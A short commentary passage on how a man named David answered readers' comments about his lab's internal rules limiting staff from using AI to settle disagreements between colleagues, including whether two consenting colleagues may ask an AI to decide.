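David did reply to a reader who thought that an emoji and some bold bullet points made the protocol look AI-written. He said he had added the emoji by hand, and he removed it.

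His only substantial reply was about using AI to settle disagreements. A reader argued that this is fine if both sides agree to it, and that if one side refuses and looks unreasonable, that is a good thing. The reader suspected that the ban was office politics, and compared it to the resistance to prediction markets inside companies, where an honest forecast can embarrass people. David answered that this didn't fit at all. He said he had never seen a document like the Lab's anywhere else, and thought many organisations outside AI would find it strange.

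His answer addresses the accusation about motives but doesn't say whether two colleagues may, if both agree, ask an AI to decide between them. The rules suggest that they may not. His reason for the first restriction, that he wants his staff to keep practising judgement, still applies because two people can stop practising it as easily as one.
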